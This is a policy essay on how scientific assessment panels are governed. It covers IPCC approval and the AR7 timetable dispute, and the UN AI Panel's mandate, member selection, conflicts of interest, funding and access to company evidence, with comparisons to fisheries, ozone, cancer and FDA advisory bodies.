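Governments that have approved a summary can't easily dispute it afterwards. According to cash.ch, the findings they adopt count as a factual basis that all of them recognise. A negotiator at a climate summit can quote a sentence to another country's delegation and point out that its own government agreed to it. The governments that exceeded the mackerel advice never had to agree to any of it, and their record of the talks only "noted" it.

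Government approval is a large part of why IPCC reports carry weight. Governments use the reports to plan, international courts have cited them, and their findings contributed to the promise in the 2015 Paris Agreement to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. It's hard to separate the effect of approval from the effect of having hundreds of expert authors, since the IPCC has always had both. But approval plausibly adds something that expertise alone doesn't, because a government with an interest in doubting climate science can always find an expert who doubts it.

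Approving a summary doesn't oblige a country's later governments to stay in the IPCC or to heed what their predecessors approved. Earlier American governments approved IPCC summaries, but American envoys skipped the Hangzhou meeting in 2025, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported, and in January 2026 the United States, which had been the IPCC's biggest funder, quit the organisation. Leaving is at least more public than quietly ignoring a report, and a country that leaves can no longer hold up sentences in the next summary.

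Approval also adds to the six to seven years that an assessment cycle lasts, though much of that time goes to three rounds of review and the quantity of research. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, the former UN negotiator Tony Oweke sees the length as partly a strength because it allows drafts to be checked thoroughly. He adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

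### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also hold up an IPCC report before there is any text to approve. They usually agree on a timetable for an assessment in "a matter of minutes", according to Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science. For the seventh assessment, they have failed to agree on one at six meetings in a row since 2024.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a UN exercise in which governments review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028, and its results are meant to guide new national targets and climate finance. The scientists who lead the working groups proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028. Several governments want the second and third reports to come out in 2029.

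IPCC members met in Addis Ababa in October 2026, and many saw the meeting as the last chance to settle the matter in time. Seven options came up during the week, and delegates reduced them to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a Third World Network report that leans towards the slower timetable, gives the dates.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
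|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The earliest and latest dates for the mitigation report are only ten months apart. The technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts go through the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under every option only the physical science report would be ready by then. The argument is presumably about whether ministers will have all three reports before the summit, which they still would under the first and fourth options.

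Countries that want more time, including India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya, say that a rushed report would shut out scientists from poorer countries, who struggle to publish their research in time for authors to use it. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters that a very fast process would leave people out. Their argument has some merit. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so the fast options would leave them less than three years to write and revise, and would give governments less time to review the drafts.

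The argument is weaker because the poorest countries disagree with it. The Least Developed Countries and the Alliance of Small Island States, which have fewer scientists and officials to spare than India or China, want all three reports by 2028, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). So do many rich countries. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor from Sweden, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry said that it was a "deliberate misrepresentation" to frame the dispute as a confrontation with oil producers, and that tying the reports to UN negotiations endangered the IPCC's independence.

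The Russian objection deserves an answer, since a panel that times its reports for a political event lets politics into its calendar. But publishing after the event has political effects too, because negotiators in 2028 would have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022, written before the first calendar year that averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Joeri Rogelj, an IPCC author from Belgium, sees no use in writing assessments that arrive too late for policymakers to use.

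The week in Addis Ababa ended without a decision when the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session on the Friday evening. He called it a "profound disappointment", Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported. Members also failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the cycle, leaving the organisation in a "serious funding crisis", according to the same article. The American withdrawal had already put the budget under significant pressure by March, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026).

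Delegates met online again at the start of December. Early on the 4th, they agreed on a 2027 budget, which saved the IPCC from a sudden loss of funding at the end of the month, and postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Skea as saying he was encouraged by the constructive tone. It also quotes Vautard, who told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's press release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

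In April, Skea had warned that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, the postponement has given the countries that wanted later dates most of what they asked for, although the other members never agreed to those dates. Because the body decides by consensus, countries that prefer delay need only block a decision. But Skea may have set the deadline early to press members to decide, and the authors have been drafting all along.

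### Why the UN AI Panel has no approval step

Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* reports that diplomats negotiated the UN AI Panel's terms over eight months in 2025, with Costa Rica and Spain steering the talks. The IPCC's trouble over its timetable was already more than a year old. Almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies, but governments disagreed about whether it should also be independent of governments.

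According to Oweke, the developing countries wanted a larger say in nominating the Panel's experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give it guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries' request fell well short of the IPCC model, since guidance on how a panel runs itself doesn't include a right to edit its findings. The request was understandable, because most of these countries have no leading AI company and few specialists of their own, and a seat in the Panel's governance would have been one of their few ways to affect what the world studies about AI. But such a link can grow, and the IPCC's plenary shows how much leverage comes from controlling a budget and a calendar alone.

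The first revision of the draft proposed an independent committee to help oversee the choice of members. Global Partners Digital (2025) complained in June that the second revision replaced the committee with a process that gave states more control. Under the final text, the Secretary-General draws up the list of members and the General Assembly appoints them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a council that would approve the Panel's report, by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't reach consensus.

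Governments also scaled back the follow-up to the Panel's reports. A draft that the United Nations (2025) posted in June would have started consultations on a new AI governance resolution, to be adopted before a UN review of digital policy in 2027. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue on AI Governance only consult governments on "common understandings" as input to that review.

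The resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025 gives the Panel no plenary of member states and no stage at which governments review or approve a report. The closest it comes to the channel developing countries wanted is a clause saying that the co-chairs brief the Assembly "to hear views", but nothing obliges the co-chairs to act on those views.

Oweke attributes the gaps to expediency, as governments that couldn't agree on detailed principles settled for a vague resolution. In the IPCC and the similar body for biodiversity, a plenary of governments adopts the rules on preparing and approving reports, conflicts of interest, and how the experts make decisions. The AI Panel has to write these rules itself, and its co-chairs and vice-chairs both set and administer them. This gives the Panel a lot of freedom, but no government has agreed to the procedure, so a government that dislikes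 a finding can attack how the Panel reached it.

### How the Panel signs off its own reports

*Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts, records co-chairs Bengio and Ressa explaining the Panel's methods to the Assembly on 19 June 2026. The 40 members split into seven working groups, and each member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions.

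At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would get time at the end to read the full text and choose whether to sign off on it. The report would record any refusal, but no member could veto the majority's view. In the end, nobody refused to sign off.

A rule like that could have helped the IPCC's governments in Berlin. With no veto, a member who objects can't delete a finding and can at most have a note added at the end. The rule doesn't remove the pressure to compromise, though. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the July report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Some of the softening that people blame on governments probably happens in any large group that writes by consensus.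 Unlike the governments, the Panel's members were settling scientific disagreements and mostly had no emissions target or catch quota at stake.

Ressa distinguished governments' interest in the Panel's work, which she called healthy, from interference. The Panel strictly limits who can see its documents and attend its meetings.

At the session, China hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, and the bloc of developing countries asked whether the report would contain any. India wanted the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and give opportunities as much attention as risks. The EU proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, and South Korea asked to see the preliminary report before the July dialogue. The Philippines suggested regular meetings while the Panel developed its later work, which comes close to the link its bloc had failed to get in the resolution.

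Bengio turned down the request for recommendations, saying that a panel that made them would quickly become politicised and would find it hard to stick to the evidence. The other requests were on the public record, but the Panel was free to accept or reject them, so they put much less pressure on it than a delegate who can hold up a sentence.

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel still hadn't shown that it was independent of states. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's outputs as they do the IPCC's, or even whether the Panel set its own agenda. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

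Governments probably have no right to approve the Panel's findings. The resolution gives them no such power and leaves the choice of thematic briefs to the Panel. The United Nations FAQ rules out "UN review or approval" of the findings, but that phrase comes in an answer about the secretariat, so read strictly it covers UN officials and not member states. No document mentions a right of approval for governments, and no delegate tried to use one in June.

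Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about influence that doesn't need a formal right. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain paid for the Panel's work, together with the Omidyar Network Fund, and the report gave neither the amounts nor any conditions. Bengio asked the Assembly in June to keep funding meetings like the one in Madrid. Influence could also come through the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to put it in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy interests, yet that office now coordinates it. The critics want pooled funding, so that no country's money supports a particular output, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

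They also asked the Panel to publish how it reaches conclusions. Britain had similarly asked in June whether the methodology would be public and how panel members and outsiders had shared the drafting. The Panel doesn't seem to have published rules of procedure since. Until it does, governments have to take its independence largely on trust, and the developing countries can cite the missing rules as a reason to revive their proposal when the Assembly reviews the Panel's terms in 2027.

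## Choosing panel members and handling their interests

Governments can't edit the UN AI Panel's reports, so their main chance to influence the content is when they help choose the authors. Companies and campaigners who stand to gain or lose from the findings have just as much reason to care who is chosen.

### How the UN filled 40 seats

The UN took applications for its AI panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The posts were unpaid, and candidates submitted a form in English and a CV of up to three pages, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide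 Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then put 40 names to the General Assembly.

Guterres called the review independent, which is fair if he meant independent of companies. But all three reviewers also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat, as he said at a press conference, according to the UN transcript. The UN's FAQ lists the criteria (expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance) but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed them, so a government that dislikes a member can't find out why that person beat the other candidates.

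The selection rules changed late in the negotiations. A draft that the UN General Assembly considered in July 2025 allowed at most two panel members per employer and dropped an earlier draft's mention of nominations by governments. Under the resolution that the General Assembly adopted in August, the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the panel can also have at most two members per nationality. The provision on nominations gave developing countries some of the larger say they had wanted.

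The nationality limit strongly affects the panel's makeup. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet the two countries hold four of the 40 seats.

Nationality is only a rough guide to what someone knows, though. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight members with posts at American universities, only two of whom count as American. The other six are the members from Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Someone who grew up in Senegal and works at Princeton may well see problems that colleagues miss. But someone like Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who runs an AI centre at Makerere University in Kampala, is more helpful for learning how AI performs in a Ugandan clinic. The UN's criteria don't distinguish between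 these two kinds of experience.

The International AI Safety Report has a much simpler selection process. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, as chair, had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. One person can assemble a team quickly and make sure its members work well together. But the report's balance then depends on that person's judgement, and a government that distrusts the chair has no reason to trust the team.

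### The vote of February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of 40. The Assembly approved it 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the 193 member states didn't vote. The Inquirer reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

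The American delegate called the Panel and the yearly dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. She had no complaint about any particular member, and choosing different experts wouldn't have answered her objection about overreach. The Panel can't regulate anything, so her warning about regulation doesn't apply to it. The Assembly had created the Panel by consensus only six months earlier.

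Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian state institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's page lists Neznamov as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission, which confirms the links. But the delegate overstated his role at the bank, because his title covers only one line of its work.

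Other members besides Neznamov have government ties. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the committee of experts on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Leslie Teo leads AI products at AI Singapore, a national programme. A rule against state ties would have excluded them too, and the Panel would have lost people who know how governments use AI. Ukraine's objection was presumably also about the war, which a conflict-of-interest rule can't settle.

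Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could only abstain on all 40 names. Voting on the whole list protects experts, because hostile governments can't remove them one at a time, but it also means that the earlier screening, which governments can't see, has to catch every serious problem. At the same meeting, Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion.

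### Outside scientists in the tuna commission

National interests cause more trouble when the scientists represent governments. In the 1990s the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, which sets catch limits for one of the world's most expensive fish, relied on scientists from its three members, Australia, Japan and New Zealand. Japan's scientists thought the stock was likely to recover and that boats could catch more. The Australian and New Zealand scientists were much more pessimistic. The three governments decided by consensus and could not agree on a change, so the limit stayed at 11,750 tonnes. In 1998 Japan started an "experimental" fishing programme on top of its quota, and a year later Australia and New Zealand took Japan to an international tribunal.

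The commission then appointed independent chairs for its scientific meetings and a small advisory panel of scientists from outside the member countries' delegations. The advisers help the national scientists reach agreement and can give the commission their own view if that fails. The national scientists keep their seats and their data. In 2011 the governments adopted a rule for setting catch limits that the scientists had developed and tested together.

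Independent advisers couldn't make up for bad data. In 2006, reviews of the Japanese market suggested that boats had been catching far more southern bluefin than reported, probably for about two decades. Both sides in the old dispute, and later the outside advisers, had been fitting models to catch figures that were too low. The commission responded by roughly halving Japan's quota.

Fisheries had a good supply of neutral outsiders, because someone who models Pacific halibut can understand a tuna model without a stake in tuna. It's harder to find neutral people who understand the most capable AI systems, since a few companies build them and employ many of the specialists. Outsiders could still chair the discussions, because chairing takes skill in judging evidence, which a statistician or an aviation safety investigator may have without having trained an AI model.

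### From "encourages" to "requires"

The UN General Assembly considered a June 2025 draft that only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". By July the draft used "requires" instead, and the adopted text kept that wording. Every candidate must provide "full disclosure" of any conflicts, which "could include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence". Candidates had to include this information in their nominations, and members must keep it up to date.

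The revision that made disclosure compulsory also dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The phrase "may affect" still covers potential conflicts, at least on a generous reading. Losing "perceived" matters more, because a panel without powers depends on its readers' trust. A member who is sure of being impartial could now honestly conclude that there is nothing to declare.

The resolution also doesn't name anyone to review the declarations, require members to step back from a topic, or make the declarations public. The Assembly does want voluntary contributions to the Panel "made public in the interest of full transparency", so outsiders have a better claim to learn who funds the Panel than who pays its members.

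### Who employs the members

Five of the 40 members work for large technology companies.

| Member | Nationality | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
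| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce |

Others have or have had business interests. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory in China, and Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientific officer of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Several academics on the Panel have also started small AI firms.

Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The July report's strongest warnings were about the most capable systems, but Nickel is the only company employee whose UN biography mentions work on frontier AI, and it describes research on alignment and democratic governance. Having company employees exposes the Panel to most of the usual suspicion but gives it only a little of the inside knowledge that might justify including them. These employees may still be useful for other reasons. Tadesse, for example, works on AI projects with governments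 and charities in Africa, which is relevant because the Panel also has to cover AI's opportunities.

The Panel's defence against conflicts of interest is that members don't answer to their employers. As UN "experts on mission", they have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The promise gives members a formal reason to refuse a manager's request, but it does less to prevent ordinary bias, because employees can tell without instructions which findings would hurt their company.

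People who warn about AI also have interests. Kahl lists the many positions Bengio holds alongside his UN post. He is on the EU's scientific panel and advises the Canadian government. He also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund. It didn't answer when asked what interests board members had declared and whether anyone had stepped aside.

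Kahl thinks each of Bengio's appointments makes sense and doesn't accuse him of anything. But he argues that each institution checks only its own decision, so nobody may have looked at how the roles affect one another. This matters for the UN AI Panel because its findings about the danger of AI could affect how much money governments give to research like LawZero's. A declaration of interests would let readers see that connection, though it wouldn't show that the findings are wrong.

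### The donors and the Byline Times investigation

The Panel depends on donors because the Assembly created it without a budget of its own. When Guterres presented the 40 names in February, a reporter pointed out that the UN was running out of money and asked how it would support the Panel. He replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". The July report acknowledges financial and in-kind help from three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, without which the Panel couldn't have done its work. The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

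Naming the four donors without the amounts probably doesn't fully meet the Assembly's request that the contributions be public. Tucker and colleagues also pointed to the missing declarations by individual members, but stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". Their article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which also receives money from the Omidyar Network and discloses this in one sentence at the end.

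On 25 September 2026, Ahmed reported in Byline Times, a British investigative newspaper, that the Panel had close ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Ties of this general kind are easy to find. LawZero, for example, started in 2025 with money from several sources, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, which had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

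It is hard to tell which way such a tie would push someone. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might gain from a calm report, or from an alarming one that led governments to restrict its less cautious rivals. Tallinn has warned publicly about the dangers of AI for many years, so he may fund LawZero for the reason he gives. The Panel summarises published research and doesn't rate or inspect any company, so the claim that it has "assessed" the companies needs qualifying. Its findings could still lead to rules that cost them a lot of money.

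When the Panel first met in March, Guterres said that its independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, but he didn't describe them. The United Nations FAQ mentions only the duty to disclose, and the July report's passage on independence mentions only the promise not to take instructions.

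In November, Kahl gave a fuller account, writing that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on measures where necessary, including recusal from particular topics. If so, the UN did more than its public documents show. The acknowledgement of "conflicts" would also be less damaging, because any organisation that carefully reads 40 experts' declarations will find some and is supposed to deal with them.

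But the UN doesn't seem to have published a rule on recusal, the declarations, or the names of any members who have stepped back. Readers can't tell whether Barral helped write about Google's models or whether Bengio helped write about AI safety research. The July report cites company publications about Meta's LLaMA models and Sberbank's GigaChat, but it also cites similar ones from many other firms, including DeepSeek and Mistral, so there's no sign of favouritism. With a published recusal rule, the Panel could briefly explain whether members can write about their own interests, instead of asking people to trust it.

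### What other panels do about interests

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for more than 20 years. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after critics found errors in its 2007 report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The reviewers recommended a strict policy, and governments adopted one in 2011.

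The IPCC's conflict of interest policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias. A conflict is a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. A bias is a strongly held opinion. Holding a view one believes to be correct is not a conflict if one doesn't stand to gain from it personally. The IPCC reviews confidential declarations of interests, and an author with a conflict usually can't serve until it is resolved. It deals with bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another.

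An example from the same month, May 2011, shows why the second part is necessary. The IPCC announced that renewable sources could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. The figure came from the most optimistic of the four scenarios, out of 164, that its report highlighted. Sven Teske, who helped create that scenario, worked for Greenpeace and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. Critics said that a campaigner had assessed his own work. The IPCC could answer that the study had passed peer review and that a large team had written the chapter. Even so, another author should have written the passage about Teske's scenario, and the press release should have led with the range across the scenarios.

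Oil company employees have worked on IPCC reports too. A scientist from ExxonMobil was a lead author of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which called for deep and rapid cuts in emissions. The scientist may still have influenced the text, but the case shows that having a company employee on a large team doesn't necessarily prevent a conclusion the company would dislike.

The AI Act requires members of the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and to declare their interests publicly. None of the five company employees on the UN AI Panel could sit on the EU's panel while keeping their jobs. The EU has a stronger reason than the UN to be strict, because an alert from its panel can start a process that ends in a fine. A company could challenge that fine in court if a competitor's employee had helped to bring it about.

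The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals, has a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel that advises governments on which chemicals industries can replace, and how soon. The panel and its committees deliberately include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, alongside academics and officials. In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson considers these engineers essential to the treaty's progress because they could judge which alternatives worked and persuade their own industries to use them.

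Halons, the gases in many fire extinguishers, are a good example. Fire-protection specialists had regarded them as almost irreplaceable. The committee on halons, which included people from the industry and the armed forces, found that much of the gas escaped through tests, training and leaks rather than in putting out fires. Users could quickly prevent much of this loss and recycle the halons they already had. Rich countries ended halon production at the start of 1994, two years before they ended production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals.

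The arrangement worked largely because governments had already agreed to cut the chemicals. Companies knew they would need substitutes, and some expected to profit from selling them, so their engineers had a reason to find out what was feasible. The engineers also came from rival firms and could spot one another's exaggerations. The process was far more contentious for methyl bromide, a pesticide, because the experts had to judge requests to exempt particular crops, and each answer directly helped or hurt somebody. AI today is more like methyl bromide, and governments haven't agreed on any reduction for most of the Panel's subjects. An AI company's employee gains little at work by finding that a danger is real and that the company could fix it at a high cost.

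The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, can invite a specialist who has essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest. The specialist attends the meeting and answers questions but can't write the sections that interpret the cancer data or take part in the final judgement.

| Body | Who can read the declarations | Can company employees sit on it? |
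|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | The UN | Yes, at most two from one company |
| IPCC | Reviewers inside the IPCC | Yes, if it can resolve the conflict |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Everyone | No, if the company provides AI |
| Montreal Protocol's technical panel | Everyone | Yes, on purpose |
| Cancer agency | The agency, which publishes relevant interests | As specialists without a say in the judgement |

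Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to publish detailed declarations for every member, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. They also want a standing committee on conflicts, with rules for recusal and balanced author teams. They think member states and the UN secretariat should make these changes. The Panel could still adopt a recusal rule itself, since it writes its own procedures.

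### What studies of votes and disclosure found

The best evidence on whether interests change experts' judgements comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs and, like a government with a non-binding panel, can ignore the result. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

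Members whose only financial tie was to the company that made the drug were more likely to vote in the company's favor than members with no ties, with odds 1.49 times as high. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting that way, a member with such a tie would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

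Some of the difference may come from companies hiring experts who already liked their products. The study can't separate that from the effect of money, but a panel choosing members faces the same problem either way. The finding about competitors also fits what happened with ozone, where rival firms kept each other honest. That finding is less reassuring for the UN AI Panel, whose company members each have a salary from a single firm, a closer tie than most in the study.

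A bias in individual votes doesn't always change the outcome. In a 2006 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 of the same agency's meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members stepped aside. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the companies but wouldn't have reversed the result of any meeting.

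The UN AI Panel doesn't vote on its findings. If its members are split evenly among its working groups, each group has about six people. A company employee in a group that small could affect a paragraph considerably, especially if they know more about the subject than the others. The whole Panel then reads the drafts, but this helps only if other members know enough to notice a problem.

Disclosure alone can make matters worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the volunteers whose advisers earned more for high guesses knew about this conflict of interest.

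| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, guesser unaware | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, guesser aware | about $24 | about $18 |

When guessers learned of the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the guesses were still higher than without disclosure. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected, or felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

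The effect on a panel is probably smaller, because scientists who sign a UN report, unlike anonymous advisers in a laboratory, have reputations to lose. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. This supports asking candidates about their interests before they apply, as the UN did, and telling them that the public will see the answers, which the Assembly's resolution doesn't promise. The coin experiment also shows that readers can't correct for a bias just by knowing about it, so someone with the power to reassign a chapter has to read the declarations too.

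### Whether to seat people who build the systems

There is a strong case for excluding employees of AI companies from a panel that relies entirely on its reputation. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that people would sometimes be right to distrust these employees because of their salaries. Their knowledge is also less useful to the UN AI Panel than it first seems, because the Panel summarises existing research and company employees usually can't share confidential results, such as their employers' unpublished tests.

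On the other hand, companies also produce much of the published research, and the people who did the work know best which results are fragile. An academic may take a benchmark score at face value when an engineer would know that some of the questions were in the model's training data. A panel without such people could make mistakes that the companies would readily point out. Excluding employees also removes only the most visible kind of interest. Professors who receive grants or consulting fees from the same companies, and former employees who still own shares in them, would all count as independent under a rule based only on current employer.

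The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private companies' insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. The cancer agency's arrangement comes closest to doing both. Company specialists could explain how systems work and correct factual errors, while other members would write the conclusions and decide how confident to be in them, so readers would know whose judgement they were getting. The resolution already lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, so it could hear from OpenAI and Anthropic without giving either a seat. However, companies might offer less help if they had no part in the conclusions, and a specialist who only answers questions can still choose what to leave out.

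The current members' terms run until February 2029, so the UN is unlikely to remove the five company employees before then. Until then, the Panel could have members stay out of drafting passages about their own employers, funders or organisations, including charities that warn about AI. The report due in May 2027 could list which members stepped back from which passages. With 40 members, the Panel would still have plenty of people to write each one.

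## Getting evidence from AI companies and reporting in time

Even a panel with no company employees would depend on AI companies, because they hold much of the newest evidence. A developer tests a model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can use it, and then chooses which results to publish. In its July report, the UN AI Panel pointed out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see the results that developers decide to share, so confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

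Scientific publishing is also slow. A journal can take a year to review and publish a paper, and many of the papers that the Panel cited in July were preprints, which researchers post online before other scientists have reviewed them. The Panel also cited an estimate that the length of the software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will become three to eight times as long during a year of review. A panel that relies on preprints will sometimes repeat errors that a reviewer would have caught, but if it waits for peer review, it will describe models that companies have already replaced.

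### What each panel can demand

The UN General Assembly told the UN AI Panel to work from existing research and gave it no right to request data, so companies and governments don't have to answer its questions. After the Panel's September brief, Guterres encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes "to engage" further, dpa-AFX reported, but he couldn't require them to. Companies have some reason to accept, since the Panel's reports go to 193 governments. But each company can choose what to discuss, and if a company stays silent, the Panel can't tell whether it has nothing to report or prefers not to share it.

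The International AI Safety Report has no legal powers either. It draws on published research, company documents and outside evaluations. Reviewers from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have commented on drafts, which helps catch mistakes about how their systems work. The companies still decide what information to publish about those systems.

The EU's scientific panel has a legal way to seek company information through the European Commission. Under the AI Act's current wording, shown on the Commission's page *Article 91*, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for information if the panel makes a "duly substantiated request" and the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

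The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the steps for requesting information from a company. A rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, makes the request, and at least a third of the members (20 out of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary (Article 15). The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account, and must give reasons if it refuses (Article 16). Only the rapporteur and the members helping with the task may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time (Article 17).

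A company that ignores the Commission's request or answers it falsely risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act. This way of getting evidence has almost no track record yet. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and could not start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models until August.

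The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint panel members to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access to the model, including its source code. Access may be more valuable than documents, because documents only cover what the company chose to measure.

The panel has to keep most of the information it gets this way secret. Members sign a confidentiality declaration, and the panel leaves trade secrets out of its published opinions. Bengio sits on both the EU panel and the UN AI Panel, but he couldn't use confidential information from the EU panel in his UN work. Secret evidence can persuade a regulator, but outside scientists can't check it, and governments elsewhere have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

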